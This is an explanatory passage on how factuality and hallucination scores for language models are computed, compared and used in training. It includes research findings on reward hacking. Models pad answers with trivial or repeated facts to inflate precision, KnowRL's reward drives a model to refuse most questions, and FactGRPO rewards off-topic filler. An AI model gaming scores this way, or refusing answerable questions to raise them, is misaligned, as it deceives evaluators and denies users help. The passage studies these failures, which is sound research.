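R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

S is the number of supported subclaims, |A| is the total number of subclaims, and K is the number of supported subclaims needed for full recall. P is precision and R is recall. The score is 0 if S is 0. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per response, across all the tested models' responses to the same kind of prompt.

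The choice of K can decide which answer wins, as these invented answers show:

| Supported subclaims | Precision | F1@5 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 33% | 18% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 of 7 | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The answer with 5 of 7 subclaims supported is best when K is 5, but the one with 10 of 20 is best when K is 10. If K is a median, adding several models that write long answers to a test could therefore change how the other models rank. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calls attempts to infer the right number of facts from models' behavior "inherently brittle", because that number also depends on the question and how much detail the user wants.

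F1@K also counts every supported subclaim, however trivial, so a model can improve both its precision and its recall by padding its answer with obvious facts.

### Trivial and repeated facts

Splitting can create trivial subclaims even when nobody is trying to raise the score. Song and colleagues' annotators noticed that SAFE had extracted four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A source that confirmed only that it is a Napoleonic museum would support two of the four.

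A model can also learn to exploit this. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a much stronger 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral to write biographies made up of obvious statements or repetitions of a safe fact. They then scored the biographies with and without Core, their method for filtering subclaims.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
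|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without Core, GPT-2's trivial biographies beat Mistral's ordinary ones by 28 points.

Core works between splitting and checking. It chooses the set of subclaims with the greatest total weight,

Σ w(i) × x(i),

where x(i) is 1 if Core keeps subclaim i and 0 if it doesn't, and w(i) is the subclaim's weight. No subclaim in the set may entail another, which removes repetitions. A minimum share of the set must also follow from the sentences that the subclaims came from, which limits the splitter's inventions. The evaluator then computes factual precision for the chosen set alone.

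The weight measures how informative a subclaim is:

w(i) = −log P(i | H)

H is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject of that kind, such as "this person exists". P(i | H) is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the subclaim is true given those statements. For a bridge, H might include "The Velo Bridge is a bridge." The subclaim "The Velo Bridge crosses something" might then have a probability of 0.99 and a weight of 0.01, while "The Velo Bridge opened in 1932" might have a probability of 0.01 and a weight of 4.6.

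Because of these weights, Core sometimes keeps a larger subclaim instead of its parts. This stops a model from earning credit by listing every possible answer. If a text states that a coin landed both heads and tails, Core keeps the combined statement, which is false, so the text scores 0. But if Core kept "Ana Ruiz, a Spanish engineer, designed the Velo Bridge" whole, a two-label evaluator would again give no credit for the parts the passage supports.

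Repetition seems to matter much less when text isn't generated to exploit the score. In the DnDScore study, Wanner and colleagues applied Core to subclaims split from ordinary biographies. Core cut the average number of subclaims from 43.5 to 24.0, but the score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%.

Core also can't prevent a system from tailoring its output to the verifier. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that filtered its citations in a way that overlapped with the automatic evaluation. Its support score in one TREC track rose from 0.83 to 0.99. In another track, where people judged the citations, versions of the system had weighted precision between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a near-perfect automatic score may partly reflect this overlap.

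### Weighting subclaims by importance

An evaluator can drop the assumption that all subclaims matter equally. *MAD-Fact* (2025) uses this formula:

weighted precision = total weight of supported subclaims / total weight of all subclaims

Suppose a user asks who designed the Velo Bridge, and an evaluator gives the subclaim about the designer a weight of 3 and the other four a weight of 1 each. The supported subclaims have a total weight of 5 out of 7, so the score is 71%. If the user had asked how long the opening was delayed, the subclaim about the delay would get the weight of 3, and the same answer would score 3/7, or 43%.

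In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether labeling subclaims by importance helps to detect serious errors. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions and requests, then rewrote each answer with its most important fact either missing or wrong. One altered answer called Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. GPT-4o also labeled each subclaim as vital, okay or less important to the question.

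The table shows the average scores. Vital precision is factual precision for the vital subclaims only.

| Kind of question | Score | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Single answer | Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended | Vital precision | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |

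For questions with a single answer, a wrong key fact lowered vital precision by 24 points and FActScore by only 6. Vital precision had a much smaller advantage for open-ended requests, such as biographies, where GPT-4o labeled 39% of the subclaims as vital. It is often unclear which fact in a biography matters most.

Neither score detected missing facts. The researchers checked for those by comparing the answers with a separate list of vital facts from source documents. For single-answer questions, coverage of these vital facts fell from 52.4% to 27.5% when the key fact was missing.

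Wanner and colleagues don't specify where numerical weights should come from, but suggest that they may depend on users' preferences and the type of question. One possible source is human labels like those in Niwa and colleagues' study, where annotators marked which subclaims answered the question directly. If evaluators publish the number of subclaims with each label and the number of refusals, readers can recalculate the score with their own weights.

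## What do these scores show about hallucination in language models?

In a 2023 study by Min and colleagues, annotators checked biographies of 183 people. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the subclaims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in PerplexityAI's.

Scores varied widely around the averages, depending on who the biography was about. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in training text. PerplexityAI's score roughly halved, although it could look people up. All three systems were also less accurate later in a biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is because training text repeats the facts that usually come first, such as nationality and profession, and because one error can lead to others.

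PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. In a sample of 30 of its unsupported subclaims, a third had a wrong word, name or number that a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted. For example, it wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Annotators had mislabeled another 10% of the sample, so even the human score is slightly off.

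These systems are now years old. Newer models do much better on similar prompts, but evaluators have also changed how they count errors.

### Recent error rates

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two tests of long answers. The first used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for major and minor errors.

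The second used FActScore's requests for biographies and LongFact, a set of questions about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places. It had two steps:

1. The model o3 listed every factual claim in the answer that was relevant to the prompt.
2. Other instances of o3 received the claims in batches of ten, with the prompt and the full answer. They searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

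The table's figures come from the card, including two of its charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The last row gives the share of questions that the model answered wrongly on SimpleQA, a test with short answers.

| Prompts | Could the model search? | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | Yes | 4.5% | 12.7% |
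| LongFact, concepts | Yes | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | Yes | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | Yes | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| LongFact, concepts | No | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| LongFact, objects | No | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Biographies | No | 3.7% | 24.2% |
| SimpleQA | No | 40% | 46% |

The hallucination rate measured for gpt-5-thinking ranges from under 1% to 40%, so no single number can summarize it. A model answering a SimpleQA question has to give one particular fact, but a model writing a biography can choose facts it is likely to get right. Newer models also aren't always more accurate. According to a *Nature* report republished by Human Progress, when the models answered LongFact questions about objects without search, the older GPT-4o got 1.1% of claims wrong, slightly fewer than gpt-5-thinking.

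OpenAI's error rate of 1.0% on FActScore's prompts is not equivalent to a FActScore of 99%, because OpenAI used the web as evidence instead of Wikipedia, a different splitter and verifier, and an "unsure" label. That label alone could make a large difference. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from model answers against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. The failure rate is therefore 45% if every unsupported claim counts, but under 3% if only contradicted claims do.

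The grader also makes mistakes. In the test on ChatGPT conversations, people agreed with its correctness judgments on only 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Still, disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with the error rates the test reports, 4.5% and 12.7%.

OpenAI's later cards mainly report relative improvements. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers three sets of prompts: ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access looked for errors in the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only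 about 30% on the other two sets. Because OpenAI deliberately chose prompts on which models tend to fail, the results don't show how often ordinary users see an error.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) counts whole responses that contain at least one error, using only conversations in which users had reported an error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier test of the same kind, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. Prompts chosen this way can make a new model's improvement look larger than it is, because they include questions that an older model got wrong partly by bad luck, some of which it might get right on a second try.

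### Medical answers and citations

The best recent figures for medical answers measure support rather than truth. Zhang and colleagues tested clinical quotes with 222 questions that a language model wrote from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. All 14 models received the same guideline sections for each question. The researchers scored each sentence containing a checkable clinical claim as a whole. A language model judged the sentence's support using only the question, the sentence and its quotes.

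The table shows six of the models. Every figure is a share of all the model's claims.

| Model | Has an exact quote | Quotes fully support the claim | Fully supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
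| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5's low score came mostly from quoting too little, not from inventing medical advice. Its quotes did not fully support 63% of its claims, but they nearly always supported at least part of the claim. When the researchers searched the sections that the model had read, they found full support for 85.1% of its claims, and its gap to GPT-5-mini shrank from 41 points to 8. Whether the partly supported claims count as hallucinations depends on whether they are checked against the quotes or the guideline.

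Citations themselves can also be wrong. The *Nature* report describes a test in which GPT-5, without internet access, fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations, about half as many as GPT-4o. That is a percentage of citations, so it isn't comparable with an error rate for claims.

### Using the score to train a model

Developers can use these scores to train a model as well as to test it. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a pipeline splits the answers into subclaims and checks them, and training makes the answers with higher scores more likely. Some methods score a batch of answers before training begins, while others score new answers as the model learns.

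*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports an independent test of five such methods. FLAME and FactAlign train models on answers scored in advance, and the other three score answers during training.

| Method | What the training rewards |
|---|---|
| FLAME | The answers with the highest factual precision among several to the same factual request |
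| FactAlign | Answers with an F1@100 above the model's own average, and supported sentences within them |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, then refusals, then wrong answers, plus points for format and for supported facts in the reasoning |
| FactGRPO | Long answers with high precision and many supported claims, plus a small bonus for relevance |
| FAITH | Short answers that suit an estimate of whether the model knows the fact, including appropriate refusals |

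The researchers first tried to repeat each published result with the original type of model and test. None of the five held up completely:

- **FLAME** improved factual precision on biographies by 2.6 points over standard training, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. The original also reported no loss of helpfulness. In the new test, FLAME won only 37.7% of comparisons with the standard model, not 51.2%.
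- **FactAlign's** published model beat its starting model by 2.7 points. A retrained version, which used a smaller model and left out part of the training data, lost 2.6.
- **KnowRL's** published model improved its reported accuracy, but mostly by refusing to answer.
- **FactGRPO** gained 1.1 points of precision on biographies, compared with 21 in the original paper. The new run used only about a tenth of the original training steps.
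- **FAITH** gained 0.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the same version in the original paper.

### The five methods in a common test

The researchers then applied all five methods to one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the results in the same way. They tested long answers with 495 requests for biographies and 253 other factual requests, and used VeriScore to score the answers against web search results. The short questions came from SimpleQA and from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

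| Model | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, other requests | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 17.0% |

No method improved significantly on the original model in any column. FAITH's 37.4% is misleading because it comes from one-sentence answers that average 0.4 supported claims. Its 10.1% on other requests is also misleading, because an answer with no claims scores zero. Without those answers, its precision on these requests would be 78.1%.

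One other gain was statistically significant. After a language model filtered out irrelevant claims, FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies was 34.2, compared with 32.5 for the original model. The gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the number of claims needed for full recall from 20 to 23.

Most of the changes came before the reward had any effect. Four of the methods begin by training the model on example answers, and this training largely determined the length and format of its output. The later reward step changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points, and none of the changes was significant.

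This is good evidence that the published gains don't transfer easily to another setup, but weaker evidence that the methods can't work. The researchers trained each method only once on the common model, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and often used less training than the original papers. FactGRPO's original improvement on biographies, from 25.9% to 47.1%, took about nine times as many training steps.

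### Saying less, or saying safer things

A model can raise its score without learning anything, and KnowRL's reward shows how. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

Answering earns less on average than refusing whenever p, the model's chance of being right, is below 2/3. A model that would be right 60% of the time earns 0.8 on average by answering and 1 by refusing, so training on this reward teaches it to refuse.

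The reward encourages refusing, but the training settings determine whether the model learns to do it. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. These runs either skipped the initial training on examples or used the learning rate in the published code, which was ten times the rate in the paper. With the initial training and the paper's rate, refusals stayed near 0.2%.

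KnowRL's published model became much more cautious. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and it gave roughly 400 fewer wrong answers, which many users would welcome. It also got only two questions right, down from nine. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the score left out refusals, so the increase doesn't mean that the model knew more.

FactGRPO's reward has a different loophole. Its main term is S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Five supported claims out of five score 0.83, and fifteen out of fifteen score 0.94, whether or not they answer the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and zero for relevance.

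Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning a model exploits the reward instead of doing the task. Their results show that such filler raises the reward, but not that training made filler more common. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for models that wrote long answers. The training run may have been too short for the model to learn to add filler.

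FAITH's reward probably didn't cause its one-sentence answers either. Average biography length had already fallen from 274 words to 3 after the first stage, which trained the model on short answers. FLAME's biographies also became shorter, with 10.6 supported claims instead of 12.0, and were no more precise.

Saying less can still be an improvement if the model mostly drops false statements. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong, so wrong answers fell by 49 percentage points while correct answers fell by two.

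Long answers can show the same pattern. On ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI counted an average of 7.2 correct claims per response from gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 from o3. Given the models' error rates, these counts imply roughly 0.3 wrong claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1 for o3. The newer model made 0.5 fewer correct claims per response and about 0.8 fewer wrong ones, so shorter answers can't explain most of its lower error rate.

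FactAlign's published model did even better in its original setup. It made about as many claims as its starting model, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. Precision alone would not distinguish this model from one that just made fewer claims.

### How accurate were the automatic labels?

Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. They judged whether web results supported each claim, whether it was relevant to the prompt and, for biographies, whether Wikipedia supported it. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

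| Labels compared | Web support | Relevance | Wikipedia support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator and automatic label | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Second annotator and automatic label | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| The two annotators | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Automatic label and the label both annotators chose | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Individual annotators' agreement with the automatic labels ranged from 0.32 to 0.62. For web support, which determines the main scores, VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. For Wikipedia support, the annotators agreed with each other clearly more than with the automatic verifier.

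VeriScore's mistakes were mostly in one direction. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If these rates held for all the biographies, the original Llama's precision would be about 57% instead of 35%:

0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35 = 0.57

This correction is rough because it ignores the claims on which the annotators disagreed. The relevance filter was also too strict, since the annotators judged only 55% of the claims it removed to be irrelevant.

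A strict verifier can still compare models fairly if it is equally strict with all of them.

### Which comparisons are valid?

A fair comparison of two models uses the same prompts, pipeline, evidence, and rules for counting refusals. Changing any of these can shift scores more than changing the model. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the original Llama's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and FLAME and FactGRPO went from scoring slightly below the original Llama to scoring above it. In another test, using a newly generated version of the LongFact questions shifted the same model's scores by about 19 points.

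Scores also aren't necessarily comparable just because the tests have the same name. In August 2025, gpt-5-thinking had errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of responses. The news site Aigazine cites a later OpenAI card that puts GPT-5 Thinking at about 1.1% and 7.3%. If the later numbers are right, the error rate for claims fell by three-quarters while the rate of responses with major errors rose by half. A change in the prompts or the grader more likely explains this than a change in the model.

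Even a fixed pipeline doesn't give the same score every time. When Amatya and colleagues reran VeriScore on the same answers, it extracted an identical list of claims from fewer than half of them. In a separate test with F1@100, they scored one model twice on 64 prompts and got results 1.5 points apart. FactGRPO's precision on biographies was only 0.9 points below the original Llama's, a gap that could easily be noise.

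Using more prompts and pairing the scores reduces noise when comparing models. The researchers scored FactAlign's published model and its starting model together on 190 prompts and compared them prompt by prompt. The published model scored 2.7 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 4.2, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

But repeating the test doesn't remove a verifier's bias toward one model's writing. In the 2023 study, Min and colleagues had human scores to compare with their automatic ones:

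| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| LLaMA, retrieval | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA, retrieval and word likelihood | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT, retrieval and word likelihood | 37.3% | 53.6% | 62.8% |

Human annotators scored PerplexityAI 13 points higher than ChatGPT. On the same passages and subclaims, one verifier reduced the lead to 3 points, and another, LLaMA with retrieval, put ChatGPT ahead by 4. LLaMA's score for PerplexityAI nearly matched the annotators' score, but its score for ChatGPT was 17 points too high.

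An invented example shows how this can reverse a small gap. Suppose that 80% of model A's subclaims are supported and 82% of model B's are. The verifier accepts 90% of the supported subclaims from either model. But A's errors sound more plausible, so it also accepts 40% of A's unsupported subclaims and only 20% of B's. The measured scores are:

A: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 80.0%

B: 0.90 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 77.4%

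Model B is more accurate, but model A scores higher, and a larger test would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. To detect the error, an evaluator needs to have people label a sample of subclaims from each model, then compare the verifier's mistakes on the two samples.
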